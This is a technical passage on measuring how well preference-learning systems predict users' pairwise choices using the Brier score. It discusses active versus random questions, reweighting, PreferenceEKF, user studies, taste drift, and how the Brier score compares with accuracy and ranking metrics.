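The recorded predictions allow a check for overconfidence, even on questions the system selected. If a forecast p is correct, its expected Brier score is p(1 − p), whatever the system's reason for asking. Suppose the system gives its favourite an 80% chance in each of 24 questions it selected. The expected score is 0.16. If the user picks the favourite only 14 times, the actual score is 0.29, more than two and a half standard errors above that. The check fails only for forecasts near 50%, where the actual and expected scores are both about 0.25 whatever the user picks.

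### A fixed set of random pairs

The developer can get an unbiased score for the kind of choices the system will face in use by drawing some pairs of that kind at random, asking the user about them, and never training on the answers. The developer can test every version of the model on these pairs, so one test set is enough for a whole learning curve. The score stays unbiased as long as the developer doesn't also use it to select settings or decide when to stop.

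Separate test questions take up the user's time. In *Vibrotactile Preference Learning*, the study of vibration signals, 40 comparisons took participants 12 minutes and 43 seconds on average, or 19 seconds each, so 20 test questions would add more than six minutes. Twenty questions would also be too few for a reliable score. For a user who picks A 70% of the time, the standard error of the Brier score would be as large as a perfect model's entire improvement over always predicting 50%.

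The test set must exclude pairs the system has already asked about. Ding and colleagues count the loss on a comparison as zero once they have its answer. This suits their goal of labeling a fixed collection of comparisons, since they no longer need to predict that answer, but it would be a misleading measure of learning. If a system asked about 60 of 100 pairs and still predicted 50% on the rest, its average loss would fall from 0.25 to 0.10 although it had learned nothing general about the user.

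A compromise that takes less of the user's effort is to mix random questions into the session, score the model's prediction for each one, and then train on the answer. A random question may improve the model less than the one the system would have picked. The scores still come from successive versions of the model, so each point on the curve is based on few answers.

### Reweighting questions drawn with known probabilities

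The third approach corrects for the selection afterwards. If the system draws each question at random with known probabilities, the developer can give less weight to the kinds of question it asks too often:

estimated score = (1/M) Σ loss / (N × q)

Here M is the number of questions asked, N is the number of pairs in the pool, and q is the probability with which the system drew that pair. Suppose a pool contains 80 easy pairs, with an expected loss of 0.09 each, and 20 hard pairs, with an expected loss of 0.25 each. The pool average is 0.122. If the system draws a hard pair 80% of the time, its unweighted score will be about 0.218. The formula gives each easy pair a weight of 4 and each hard pair a weight of 0.25, which brings the expected score back to 0.122.

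Reweighting makes the estimate noisier, because the few easy answers now count heavily. By a standard rule of thumb, 40 answers with these weights are about as informative as 12 random ones. The method fails completely if the system always asks the single best question, since every other pair then has zero probability of being chosen. Asking the best question 70% of the time and a random one otherwise gives every pair some chance, but in a large pool the best question then gets a weight close to zero, so the estimate is practically the same as the average over the random questions. Reweighting is useful mainly when the system spreads its choices over many pairs.

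*On Statistical Bias In Active Learning* (2021) develops weights of this kind for active learning, in which the system selects its own training examples. The paper focuses mainly on training. The weights usually give a better estimate of the loss, but removing the bias can make a neural network trained on little data perform worse. *Addressing Bias in Active Learning with Depth Uncertainty Networks... or Not* (2021) explains that this happens because two errors partly cancel. Selecting hard examples makes the measured loss too high, while overfitting makes it too low.

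*Understanding Approximation for Bayesian Inference in Neural Networks* (2022) separates the bias from selection, which weights can remove, from the bias of testing a model on its own training data, which they can't. A developer who reweights an evaluation should therefore use predictions that the system recorded before it was trained on the answers.

| | Extra answers needed | Bias | Main weakness |
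|---|---|---|---|
| Predict, then learn | None | Usually too high, because the questions are hard | Shows no progress on predictions near 50% |
| Fixed random pairs | The whole test set | None, if the developer doesn't tune to it | Few answers, so a noisy score |
| Reweighting | None | None, if every pair has a known chance above zero | A few heavily weighted answers dominate |

### PreferenceEKF

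Zhou and Biyik provide one of the few published examples of a Brier score tracked question by question. Their method, PreferenceEKF, takes its name from the extended Kalman filter, an algorithm common in robotics that estimates a hidden quantity from a series of noisy observations. PreferenceEKF treats the user's reward function as the hidden quantity and each answer as an observation.

The filter keeps a best estimate and a measure of its uncertainty. Suppose it tracks a single number, the difference in score between two flights, with estimate m and variance v. It predicts the direct flight with probability p, from the Bradley-Terry formula. After the answer y, the update is

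gain = v × h / (v × h² + 0.07), where h = p(1 − p)

new m = m + gain × (y − p)

new v = v × (1 − gain × h)

The 0.07 is the assumed noise in each answer. Suppose m is 0.85 and v is 1, so p is 0.70. If the traveller picks the direct flight, p rises to 0.80. If she picks the other, it falls to 0.39. Either way v drops to 0.61, so the next answer will usually move the estimate less. The filter's steps shrink as v falls, whereas the simple update rule described earlier for flight scores has a fixed step size.

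The real system does this for 200 numbers at once. It first trains a small neural network on 8 warm-up answers, saves 200 snapshots of the weights during training, and uses them to find the directions in which the weights vary most. The filter then searches only along those directions. To pick a question, the system samples 100 networks from its current probability distribution over the weights and looks for the pair with the highest information gain. It updates on the newest answer alone, while the competing methods retrain on all the answers so far.

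The assumed noise of 0.07 looks low. The true variance of an answer is p(1 − p), which is above 0.07 for any probability between about 8% and 92%, so the filter may give surprising answers too much weight. Zhou and Biyik report that its performance is sensitive to these noise settings. When the initial uncertainty was set too high and the assumed noise too low, its predictions on test questions improved for a few rounds and then steadily got worse, which a developer could not notice without test answers.

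#### Random against active questions

The main experiment covers 12 tasks with simulated walking robots, a robotic hand that twirls a pen, and mazes. For each task, the system can ask 60 questions, chosen from a pool of 150,000 pairs of recordings. A program answers them, and picks the recording with the lower true reward roughly 5% to 15% of the time. After every answer, Zhou and Biyik score the model on 3,000 test questions.

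They compare learning speed by the area under the curve of test log-likelihood, which is log loss with the sign reversed, so higher is better. Each method ran 12 times per task with active questions and 12 times with random ones:

| Method | Gain from active questions | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| PreferenceEKF | 0.01 | 0.077 |
| Ensemble of five networks | 0.12 | below 0.001 |
| Laplace approximation | 0.04 | 0.011 |
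| Sampling the network's last layer | 0.03 | below 0.001 |
| Dropout | −0.02 | 0.825 |

The ensemble gained the most from choosing its own questions, but it was still 0.05 behind active PreferenceEKF, so the choice of model mattered more than the choice of questions. For PreferenceEKF the gain was not statistically significant, and Zhou and Biyik conclude that the active version performs on par with the random one. Mixing in random questions to measure progress would therefore barely reduce PreferenceEKF's performance, though it would reduce the ensemble's more.

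The benefit of active questions also depended on how the system picked them. When the systems asked about the pairs with the most uncertain predictions instead of those with the highest information gain, active PreferenceEKF did no better than its random counterpart. In a further test on crowdsourced answers from real people, no method predicted the answers well and no active version beat its random counterpart. Zhou and Biyik suspect this was because people in the crowd had conflicting tastes, while their method assumes a single user.

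#### What the calibration test supports

In the calibration test mentioned earlier, PreferenceEKF came second to the active ensemble on the Brier score but had the lowest ECE. The paper plots the results as curves over the session, without a table of values. The figure's caption describes three runs on one walking-robot task, but the appendix lists the figure among those that pool all 12 tasks.

If the caption is right, the test can reveal large differences between methods but can't show which of the top two is better. If two methods are equally good, there is still a 10% chance that all three runs of one, whichever method that is, will beat all three runs of the other. The test also compares ten curves, an active and a random one for each of five methods, which makes it more likely that one will come out ahead by chance. The shaded bands in the figure show one standard deviation, but a 95%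 interval for an average of three runs extends about 2.5 standard deviations each way.

The ECE ranking needs extra care because the preferred recording always comes second in the test data, and a fixed order can distort ECE, as explained earlier. ECE is still meaningful if it compares the model's probability for the recording it rates higher with how often that recording is the preferred one. The reliability diagrams cover only half of the probability scale, which suggests that Zhou and Biyik calculated ECE this way. If they didn't, overconfident models would rank higher.

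### Studies with real users

Few studies plot the Brier score against the number of answers, and the closest ones don't use live users' choices between two options. *Causal Preference Elicitation* (2026) defines a Brier score for each step of questioning, but it scores predictions of an expert's answers about cause and effect rather than of a user's preferences.

The largest relevant experiment, in *Adaptive Querying with AI Persona Priors* (Wang, Wu and Zeevi, 2026), uses recorded survey answers from 17,692 people. Each person had answered up to 91 questions about their values, with four possible answers per question. The researchers picked five questions at random as targets and let the system ask the others. The system represents each person as a mixture of 2,058 personas, whose likely answers come from a language model. After each answer, the system gives more weight to the personas that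 were more likely to give it.

Wang and colleagues report log loss, Brier score and a third measure, and find the same pattern with all three. These are their log losses on the five targets, where equal probabilities for the four answers would score 1.386:

| Questions asked | 5 | 10 | 15 | 20 | 30 | 50 | 86 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 1.033 | 1.022 | 1.015 | 1.010 | 1.005 | 1.000 | 0.998 |
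| Same optimised list for everyone | 1.039 | 1.020 | 0.991 | 0.977 | 0.981 | 0.988 | 0.998 |
| Chosen after each answer | 1.019 | 1.006 | 1.001 | 0.999 | 0.997 | 0.998 | 0.998 |

Adapting the questions to each person worked best for the first 10 questions, but by 15 the optimised list did better. Wang and colleagues suggest that the adaptive system settles on the wrong personas too early, so its later questions refine the mistake. With the optimised list, predictions got worse after 20 questions. Extra questions kept helping for simulated people who matched one of the personas, so the likely cause is the mismatch between personas and real people.

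*On Preference Learning Based on Sequential Bayesian Optimization with Pairwise Comparison* proposes tracking progress by the system's own uncertainty. This measure, called remaining system uncertainty, needs no test answers and no knowledge of the user's true preferences, and it worked in simulations. But a system with the wrong model can become more certain while its predictions get worse, so the measure can't replace testing those predictions against the user's answers.

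Most studies with live users don't report a proper score. *Vibrotactile Preference Learning* reports 92.3% accuracy, based on 13 people who answered four test questions each, which is 48 correct predictions out of 52. The reported range of 85% to 100% must be across the four types of question, since one person's accuracy could only be a multiple of 25%. The system compared its predicted best signal with its predicted worst and with a middling one, compared two very different signals with a large predicted gap, and repeated one question with the options swapped. It chose hard questions for training but easy ones for this test, so 92.3% is probably higher than the accuracy on random pairs would be. The model produces probabilities, so recording them for the same 52 answers would have been enough to calculate a Brier score.

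Pădurean, Kamalaruban and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Personalized Alignment with a Few User Preference Queries*, tested their system, UserAlign, with 960 people. It asks a user to compare a few candidate answers or images and then picks a favourite for her. To learn quickly, it treats each answer as free of noise and rules out every set of tastes that contradicts it. Pădurean and colleagues report how often people preferred the final pick to a standard answer from the same language or image model. These are the results for participants who followed their own tastes:

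| | Comparisons | UserAlign | Random questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Food advice | 5 | 79.2% | 73.3% |
| Food advice | 10 | 85.8% | 76.7% |
| Images | 10 | 79.8% | 78.3% |
| Images | 20 | 82.4% | 79.2% |

Each figure has a standard error of 3 to 4 percentage points, so the 9-point lead on food advice is suggestive and the lead on images could easily be due to chance. The measure shows whether the system found something the user likes, not how good its probabilities are or how accurately it predicts held-out pairs. A system can find something she likes and still predict her other choices badly.

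In *From Weights to Words*, Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas (2026) come closer to a learning curve. They asked 450 people to make 20 choices each about moral dilemmas, and 449 others to choose between films. For each person, they trained models on between 1 and 19 of the choices and tested them on choices left out of training. Accuracy rose steadily when the model used a small set of meaningful features, such as a film's emotional depth, and stayed flat when it used random ones. They needed no extra test questions because the pairs did not depend on earlier answers. In a system that chooses questions based on earlier answers, an answer left out of training would still have influenced the later questions. The study reports only accuracy, but its Bradley-Terry models also produce the probabilities needed for a Brier curve.

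*Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models* plots how the probability given to live users' preferred answers changes after each minute of questioning. Minutes are a sensible unit because some questions take much longer to answer than others. But this measure averages probabilities, which rewards exaggeration, so a rising curve could mean that the predictions are better or only more confident.

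### When tastes change

All of these measurements become harder to interpret if the user's tastes change during the test. *Vibrotactile Preference Learning* assumes that tastes stay the same within one session, and lists habituation and fatigue among the effects it leaves out.

*PREFER* (Roy, Capponi and Goyal, 2026) defines drift in a shopper's interests for a system that summarises product reviews. The system represents those interests as weights that add up to one, and drift is the sum of the absolute changes in the weights from each round to the next. If a shopper moves from 50% durability, 30% price and 20% comfort to 30%, 50% and 20%, the drift is 0.4. But nobody can observe the true weights. A developer who applied this formula to *estimated* weights would find drift even in a user whose interests stayed the same, because the estimates move with every noisy answer.

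The options a system shows can also influence what people choose. In *On Preference Learning Based on Sequential Bayesian Optimization with Pairwise Comparison*, each question compares the last winner with a new option. If people come to favour what they have seen before, the system will treat the effect of familiarity as a real preference. Questions that leave out recent winners would help to detect this effect, but swapping the positions of the options wouldn't fix it. Roy and colleagues include a version of their system that adds some randomness to what it shows, with less of it as the system learns, so that an inaccurate early estimate doesn't determine everything the shopper sees. The system's chance of selecting each item then follows a known formula, which could also supply the probabilities for reweighting.

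A developer can watch for changes in a user's taste by averaging the Brier score over a rolling window of the latest answers. Suppose a model has correctly learned that a user picks A 70% of the time, which gives an expected score of 0.21. If she starts picking A only 30% of the time, the expected score rises to 0.37. With 20 answers in the window, this is a rise of about four standard errors. If she instead starts picking A 50% of the time, the expected score rises to 0.29. That rise is only about two standard errors, which is easy to miss. The window should contain only randomly chosen questions, because otherwise a change in the questions can look like a change in the user.

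Repeating a few anchor questions at intervals helps to separate drift from noise. A user with stable tastes contradicts herself equally often after ten minutes and after ten days, unless she remembers her first answer. If a user's tastes drift, contradictions become more frequent as the time between repeats grows, and her answers tend to shift in the same direction.

Anchors work best on strong preferences. If a user picks A 70% of the time, a complete reversal of her taste would raise the rate of contradictions only from 42% to 58%. If she picks A 95% of the time, the rate would rise from 9.5% to 90.5%. With three such anchors, two or more contradictions would occur only about 2.5% of the time if her taste had not changed.

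**Forgetting old answers.** Another test is to train a second model on only the recent answers. If tastes are stable, the model trained on all the answers should usually predict better. If the second model is better on recent random questions and worse on early ones, the user has probably changed, and the system should give old answers less weight. A model that updates after every answer doesn't necessarily do this. PreferenceEKF adds a little uncertainty each round, but the total added over 60 questions is less than a tenth of its starting uncertainty in each direction, so it would adapt slowly to a new taste.

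### Monitoring one session

For a session of 40 questions, a reasonable procedure would be:

1. **Define the pool.** Decide what choices the system will face in use, and draw the random questions from those. An assistant that will book flights needs test questions about flights the user might really take.

2. **Fix the schedule in advance.** For example, let the system select 24 questions, spread 12 random ones evenly through the session, and repeat 4 earlier ones near the end with the options swapped. At 19 seconds per question, this takes about 13 minutes.

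3. **Record every prediction before the answer arrives**, along with the type of question and the version of the model. If the system draws its questions with known probabilities, record those too.

4. **Calculate the Brier score on the random questions only**, and compare it with 0.25. With 12 answers the standard error is about 0.05 for a user who picks A 70% of the time, so the score can raise an alarm but can't confirm a small improvement.

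5. **Check the selected questions for overconfidence** by comparing their total loss with the total of p(1 − p).

6. **Use strong preferences as anchors.** Repeat questions that the system predicted at 90% or more and got right. If the user contradicts herself on two of them, ask again before changing the model, since she may simply be tired.

7. **Don't stop because the Brier score looks good.** A low score after few answers is often luck, and stopping there would lock it in. *VISTA* (2026) describes a better rule for a system that learns people's values from survey answers. It stops when the best remaining question would provide less than a set fraction of the information that the best first question offered. The information that counts is about the answers the system needs to predict, not about the user in general.

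8. **Combine sessions to judge the method.** With 100 users, each of the 12 random positions has 100 answers, which reduces the standard error at each point to about 0.02. The result is a curve of Brier score against number of choices for real users, at no cost beyond the questions they were already answering.

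## How does the Brier score differ from accuracy and ranking metrics?

Ranking metrics depend only on how a model orders the options, while the Brier score depends on the probabilities it assigns to them. A model can therefore have high accuracy and a poor Brier score, or the reverse.

### Four ranking metrics

**Pairwise accuracy** is the share of held-out comparisons in which the model gives the higher score to the option the user chose. *RewardUQ* calls this "win rate" and counts ties as errors. In the earlier table of five choices, the model favoured the chosen option three times, so its accuracy is 60%. Accuracy doesn't measure how confident the model was, so the wrong forecast of 80% counts the same as the wrong forecast of 60%.

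**AUC** compares predictions across different choices. It is the probability that the model gave A a higher probability in a random choice where the user picked A than in a random choice where she picked B, with ties counting as half. In the same table, the user picked A when the predictions were 0.70 and 0.90, and B when they were 0.60, 0.20 and 0.80. Five of the six pairs are in the right order, so AUC is 0.83. AUC depends only on the order of the predictions, so halving all five would leave it at 0.83, although the model would then give B the higher probability every time. AUC is also undefined when only one outcome occurs, as in a dataset that always lists the chosen option first.

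**Kendall's tau** compares two rankings of the same options, such as the model's and the user's:

tau = (pairs in the same order − pairs in opposite order) / all pairs

Kendall's tau is 1 for identical rankings and −1 for reversed ones. Four flights form six pairs, so a model that swaps two neighbouring flights gets five pairs right and one wrong, for a tau of (5 − 1)/6, or 0.67. Tau does not account for the size of the score differences or where in the list a mistake occurs.

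**NDCG**, or normalised discounted cumulative gain, gives more weight to the top of the list. Each option has a relevance value, such as a star rating. The calculation divides each value by log₂(position + 1), adds up the results, and divides this total by the total for the best possible order. Suppose four flights have relevance values of 3, 2, 1 and 0. Swapping the top two gives an NDCG of 0.92 and swapping the bottom two gives 0.99, while tau is 0.67 in both cases. Many studies count only the first few positions. For example, NDCG@5 ignores everything after the fifth.

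NDCG also doesn't measure how likely a user is to want the items on the list. *Confidence Calibration for Recommender Systems and Its Applications* (Kweon, 2024) gives the example of two users, one with a 30% chance of liking the third item on their list and the other with a 90% chance. The item's position is the same for both users, so it doesn't show this difference.

### Same order, different Brier scores

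Multiplying all the score differences by the same positive factor, as in the earlier example of tripled flight scores, changes the Brier score but not the order of the options. Accuracy, tau and NDCG therefore stay the same. AUC also stays the same, because the logistic function is increasing, so the predictions keep their order across choices.

Suppose a traveller picks the flight she favours 70% of the time, whatever the pair, and her favourite is equally likely to be A or B. Three models all identify her favourite correctly but differ in confidence:

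| Forecast for her favourite | Score difference | Accuracy | AUC | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.51 | 0.04 | 70% | 0.70 | 0.246 |
| 0.70 | 0.85 | 70% | 0.70 | 0.210 |
| 0.99 | 4.60 | 70% | 0.70 | 0.294 |

The booking assistant, which books without asking when the predicted probability is above about 0.89, would ask every time with the first two models. With the third it would book every time and lose an average of 8.5 minutes per flight. Underconfidence can also waste time. If undoing a wrong booking took 8 minutes instead of 40, booking without asking would save time on average at probabilities above 0.62. The assistant would then save an average of 1.1 minutes per flight with the second model and nothing with the first.

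Accuracy can miss this kind of change in real reward models. In *From Soft Targets to Reward Signals*, Lin, Wei and colleagues (2026) trained 60 reward models, some on ordinary labels and others on softened labels, which replace a label of 1 with a number between 0.9 and 1. Softened labels reduced the average size of the score differences by 7% to 22%, depending on the training method and how the researchers assigned the labels. Average accuracy stayed within one percentage point of the average for ordinary labels.

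### Higher accuracy, worse Brier score

A model can also score better than another on one measure and worse on the other. Suppose the traveller picks her favourite 90% of the time on the easy half of the pairs and 55% of the time on the close half.

| | Model 1 | Model 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Forecast for her favourite on easy pairs | 0.60 | 0.90 |
| Forecast for her favourite on close pairs | 0.55 | 0.45 |
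| Accuracy | 72.5% | 67.5% |
| Brier score | 0.214 | 0.174 |

Model 1 always favours the right flight, so no model can have a higher expected accuracy. But its forecasts for the easy pairs are 30 percentage points too low, which adds 0.045 to its Brier score. Model 2 favours the wrong flight on every close pair, which lowers its accuracy by 5 percentage points. Its forecasts for those pairs are only 10 percentage points off, which adds only 0.005 to its Brier score.

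Accuracy measures only whether a forecast favours the right option. Forecasting 0.45 instead of 0.55 therefore reverses the result, while forecasting 0.60 instead of 0.90 has no effect. This suits a system that only needs to put the likely favourite on top, but the second error is usually worse for a system that acts on the probabilities.

### Separating confidence from order with temperature scaling

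Recalibration shows how much of a difference in Brier scores is due to confidence and how much to order. The simplest method is temperature scaling, which divides every score difference by one number T, the temperature:

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(s_A − s_B)/T)

A temperature above 1 moves every prediction towards 50%, and one below 1 moves them away. The developer chooses the temperature that gives the best log loss on held-out choices. Park and colleagues note that minimising the Brier score also works. For the model that forecast 0.99 when the true probability was 0.7, a temperature of 5.4 corrects the forecast and lowers the Brier score from 0.294 to 0.210. The drop of 0.084 is the part of its error that came from overconfidence. The ranking metrics stay the same because the order of the options hasn't changed.

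Murphy's reliability term is also how much relabelling the predictions would lower the Brier score. In *Rethinking Early Stopping*, Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues (2025) prove an equivalent result for every proper scoring rule, including log loss. Temperature scaling uses only one kind of relabelling, so it can miss part of the calibration error. It captures all of the error if, for instance, the score differences follow one bell curve when the user picks A and its mirror image when the user picks B.

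Recalibration also improves on the simple safeguard of keeping the version with the lowest validation score, which is a compromise because calibration and the ability to tell choices apart often peak at different times. Berta and colleagues compare versions by their loss after temperature scaling, then recalibrate the one with the lowest loss. In tests on images and tables, this usually gave a lower final log loss, though results were noisier on small datasets. For developers who don't want to fit a temperature after every pass, they suggest comparing versions by Brier score, which reacts less than log loss to sudden changes in confidence.

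Lin and colleagues fitted a temperature to each of their reward models on 11,026 comparisons to correct its overall level of confidence, then tested the models on 11,535 others. Across the 20 combinations of training method and label type, Brier scores ranged from 0.171 to 0.180 and accuracy from 72.3% to 73.8%. After this correction, the two measures mostly agreed, with the same combination best on both and another worst on both. The differences between types of softened label were small enough to be chance.

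### Isotonic regression and the danger of small samples

A single temperature can't fix a model that is overconfident on some pairs and underconfident on others. Isotonic regression is more flexible because it can fit any curve that never decreases. The developer sorts the held-out choices by predicted probability and starts with each outcome, 1 or 0, as its own block. Whenever a block has a lower average than the one before it, she merges the two, and she repeats this until the averages no longer fall. Each block's average is the new prediction for that part of the scale.

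With unlimited data, the two methods would have these effects on Models 1 and 2:

| Brier score | Model 1 | Model 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.214 | 0.174 |
| After temperature scaling | 0.180 | 0.173 |
| After isotonic regression | 0.169 | 0.170 |

After isotonic regression, Model 1 has the better Brier score. Isotonic regression can map Model 1's 0.60 to 0.90 and leave 0.55 alone, which brings the model to its noise floor. A single temperature can't do this, because stretching 0.60 far enough would also make the forecasts on close pairs much too high. Model 2 orders the close pairs wrongly, and a curve that never decreases can't reverse them. It can at best merge 0.45 and 0.55 into 0.50. Model 1 therefore had the better ordering before recalibration, and its poor Brier score came from miscalibration that a developer could fix.

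This flexibility can cause overfitting when there are few choices. In the table of five choices, the outcomes sorted by prediction are 0, 0, 1, 0 and 1. The third and fourth are out of order, so isotonic regression averages them, and the new predictions are 0, 0, 0.5, 0.5 and 1. The Brier score on these five choices falls from 0.228 to 0.10, but most of the improvement is overfitting. The new curve gives B a probability of 1 whenever the original forecast is 0.60 or lower, based on only two choices.

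Temperature scaling fits only one number, but it can still make forecasts worse when fitted on too few choices. If a model forecasts 0.8 for every favourite when the true probability is 0.7, the error adds 0.01 to its Brier score. A temperature fitted on n choices makes the forecast match the observed frequency, whose sampling error adds about 0.21/n on average. With 10 choices that is 0.021, so recalibration makes the model worse on average. It breaks even at about 21 choices. A user who picks her favourite 90% of the time also has a 35% chance of picking it in all 10 choices, in which case the best-fitting temperature is zero and every forecast becomes a certainty.

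Fitting one temperature to many users' choices avoids this problem, but assumes that the model is equally overconfident about all of them. Reward models have the same difficulty with different kinds of prompt. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) points out that the same reward score may correspond to one probability of a good answer for a coding question and another for a piece of creative writing, so a single curve for converting scores to probabilities can't be right for both. The curve also goes out of date when developers use the reward model to train a language model, because the language model's answers and their scores change during training.

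### Scores that were never probabilities

Recommender systems can rank items well without giving good probabilities. Many learn only to score the items a user has clicked above the items she hasn't. Their scores can be any number, and nothing in the training ties a score of 3 to a particular chance that she will like the item.

Kweon recalibrated five such models on two datasets, one of songs and one of coats. In the test data, users had rated randomly selected items, so the ratings weren't limited to things they had sought out. One method was Platt scaling, which fits two numbers, a and b, to the score s of a single item:

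P(user likes the item) = 1 / (1 + e^−(a·s + b))

The offset b is needed because an item's score has no natural zero. For a comparison between two options with arbitrary labels, b should be zero, so Platt scaling is the same as temperature scaling with a = 1/T.

For one of the song models, a crude rescaling of the scores to between 0 and 1 gave an expected calibration error of 0.49. Platt scaling cut the error to 0.013 but left the model's NDCG@5 at 0.62, because a positive slope a keeps the items in the same order. A second song model ranked items better, with an NDCG@5 of 0.64, but was less well calibrated after Platt scaling, with an error of 0.052.

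The coat data had only about 700 interactions for fitting the curves, which made isotonic regression less reliable. For two of the five models, its log loss was 0.51 and 0.54, compared with about 0.48 for Platt scaling on both. Isotonic regression did slightly better on another model, but Platt scaling, the simpler method, was the safer choice on this data.

Clicks cause a further problem, because a user who didn't click on an item may never have seen it. If she has a 20% chance of seeing a coat and a 50% chance of liking it, the chance of a click is 10%. A model recalibrated on clicks would predict 10%, which is correct for clicks but far too low for preferences. Kweon corrects for this by giving more weight to clicks on items that the user was unlikely to see, using each item's popularity to estimate that chance. For one model of the coat data, this reduced the calibration error after Platt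 scaling from 0.041 to 0.022.

### The Brier score as an average over decisions

One reason to prefer the Brier score for systems that act is that it averages, over every possible threshold for acting, the losses from using the model's probabilities to make decisions.

A system should act when the probability of being right is above

c = cost of a wrong action / (cost of a wrong action + gain from a right one)

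For the booking assistant this is 40/45, or 0.89. To compare different thresholds on one scale, let acting wrongly cost 2c and failing to act when action was right cost 2(1 − c). Now suppose the model gives a probability of p and the threshold could be anything from 0 to 1. If action turns out to be wrong, the system loses 2c at every threshold below p, and the average loss is

∫₀ᵖ 2c dc = p²

If action turns out to be right, the system loses 2(1 − c) at every threshold above p, and the average loss is

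∫ₚ¹ 2(1 − c) dc = (1 − p)²

These are exactly the two possible Brier losses.

A Murphy curve plots a model's average loss at each decision threshold. Dimitriadis, Gneiting and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating probabilistic classifiers*, point out that the area under the curve is the Brier score and the curve's height at a threshold of 0.5 is the error rate, or one minus accuracy. Accuracy therefore measures decisions at a single threshold, which is the right one only if a wrong action does as much harm as a right one does good. If one model's curve is below another's at every threshold, it is the better model for every user, however she weighs that harm against that good.

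The curves of Models 1 and 2 cross, which explains why accuracy and the Brier score rank them differently. For simplicity, suppose A is always the traveller's favourite and the assistant must decide whether to book it.

| Threshold for booking | Better model | Contribution to the gap in Brier scores |
|---|---|---|
| 0.45 to 0.55 | Model 1 | 0.005 |
| 0.60 to 0.90 | Model 2 | 0.045 |
| All others | Equal | 0 |

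Model 1 is better at thresholds in a narrow band around 0.5, the only threshold that accuracy uses. Model 2 is better over a much wider range, because Model 1 never forecasts above 0.60 and so misses all the safe bookings. The difference between their Brier scores is 0.045 − 0.005 = 0.040. The booking assistant's threshold of 0.89 is just inside the range where Model 2 is better.

Log loss also averages over thresholds, but gives much more weight to those near 0 and 1. *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation* (Flores, Schiff and colleagues, 2025) describes a result by the statistician David Hand that for a calibrated model, AUC averages over thresholds drawn from the model's own predictions. Comparing two models by AUC therefore means evaluating them on different mixes of decisions, and neither mix is based on how much mistakes harm the user.

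AUC and similar metrics make more sense when the system has a fixed number of places to fill. If a page always shows ten films, the tenth only has to be better than the eleventh, so there is no threshold to meet. For separate decisions, such as whether to book each flight, Flores and colleagues recommend the Brier score or log loss when the threshold is uncertain. Few researchers follow this advice. Flores and colleagues used a language model to survey 2,610 papers from three conferences in 2024, and found that at two of the conferences, more than half of the papers reported accuracy for yes/no predictions. Fewer than 15% used a proper scoring rule.

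For calibrated models, the Brier score and ranking metrics such as AUC largely agree. AUC is the area under the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve, which shows the true positive and false positive rates at every threshold. Dimitriadis and colleagues prove that if two models are calibrated, their ROC curves cross the same number of times as their Murphy curves, which show the average loss from decisions made at each threshold. So if one calibrated model has a better ROC curve throughout, it also makes better decisions at every threshold.

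### When only some thresholds matter

Averaging over every threshold is also the Brier score's main weakness, because most systems use only a few of them. Assel, Sjoberg and Vickers (2017) argue in *The Brier score does not evaluate the clinical utility of diagnostic tests* that the score can rank models incorrectly for a particular use.

In their main example, 20% of patients have cancer that has spread. Missing it is dangerous and treating it is fairly harmless, so doctors should treat even at a low probability. One test catches 95% of the cases but gives a false alarm for half of the healthy patients. The other catches only half of the cases and gives a false alarm for 5% of the healthy ones. Assel and colleagues compare the tests by net benefit:

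net benefit = true positives − false positives × c/(1 − c)

Both counts are shares of all patients. At a threshold of 5%, a false alarm counts 1/19 as much as a case caught.

| | Brier score (lower is better) | Net benefit at 5% (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitive test (catches 95%) | 0.139 | 0.169 |
| Specific test (catches 50%) | 0.117 | 0.098 |
| Treat everyone | 0.800 | 0.158 |

The Brier scores for the two tests use the actual probability of disease after each result. The specific test has the better Brier score, although doctors would do better to treat everyone than to follow its results.

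The net benefit figures exaggerate the gap between the tests because they count only patients with a positive result as treated. After a negative result on the specific test, a patient still has a 12% chance of disease, so a doctor with a 5% threshold would treat everyone regardless of the result, for a net benefit of 0.158. The sensitive test is still better, at 0.169, so the objection stands. The Brier score ranks the tests in the wrong order because it includes thresholds that no doctor would use for this disease, such as 50%, where the specific test is better.

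The Brier score can also favor the more harmful of two miscalibrated models. Assel and colleagues found that a model that overestimated risk had a worse Brier score than one that underestimated it (0.171 against 0.154), although overestimating was less harmful at a threshold of 5%.

Flores and colleagues accept the objection but not the conclusion that the Brier score should be abandoned. Their solution is to average only over the thresholds that matter, from a to b. In the calculation, any prediction below a becomes a and any above b becomes b. With the same scale of costs as above,

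limited score = [average of (y − clipped p)² − average of (y − clipped y)²] / (b − a)

Flores and colleagues leave out the factor of 2 when they describe this as an average loss, but the omission doesn't affect comparisons between models. For thresholds from 5% to 20%, the sensitive test in the example gets 0.118 and the specific test 0.160, so the sensitive test now correctly ranks first. When they repeated the original comparisons with their score, its rankings closely followed those of net benefit at the 5% threshold.

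Another test used models that predict breast cancer. Experts disagree about when to recommend a preventive drug, with suggested risk thresholds from 1.66% to 3%. One model, trained with a threshold of 2% in mind, had the worst ordinary Brier score, 0.042 against 0.026 for the other three. When the score was restricted to the disputed range of thresholds, the same model did best, with 0.00055 against 0.00066.

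For the booking assistant, a sensible range might be 0.80 to 0.95. The three models that forecast 0.51, 0.70 and 0.99 for a true probability of 0.7 would then score 0.175, 0.175 and 0.525. The first two get the same score because the assistant would ask the user either way. The limited score is therefore proper but not strictly proper, since it gives the same score to a correct forecast and an incorrect one on the same side of the range. A developer who later lowers the threshold would have to test the models again. Hoessly makes a similar point about net benefit, which measures whether predictions are useful rather than how close they are to the true probabilities.

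In *Weighted Brier Score*, Zhu, Zheng and Chan (2024) propose a less abrupt alternative that weights each threshold by how many people are likely to have it. A younger patient might want surgery at a 10% risk and an older one only at 20%, so no single threshold suits both. Zhu and colleagues suggest weights that follow a beta distribution, a family of curves between 0 and 1 that includes the ordinary Brier score's equal weights. A beta distribution with parameters 8 and 2 would peak at 0.875, near the booking assistant's threshold. The score remains strictly proper as long as every threshold has some weight. Flores and colleagues object that practitioners would find it hard to justify the exact shape of the curve, but can usually name a lowest and a highest reasonable threshold.

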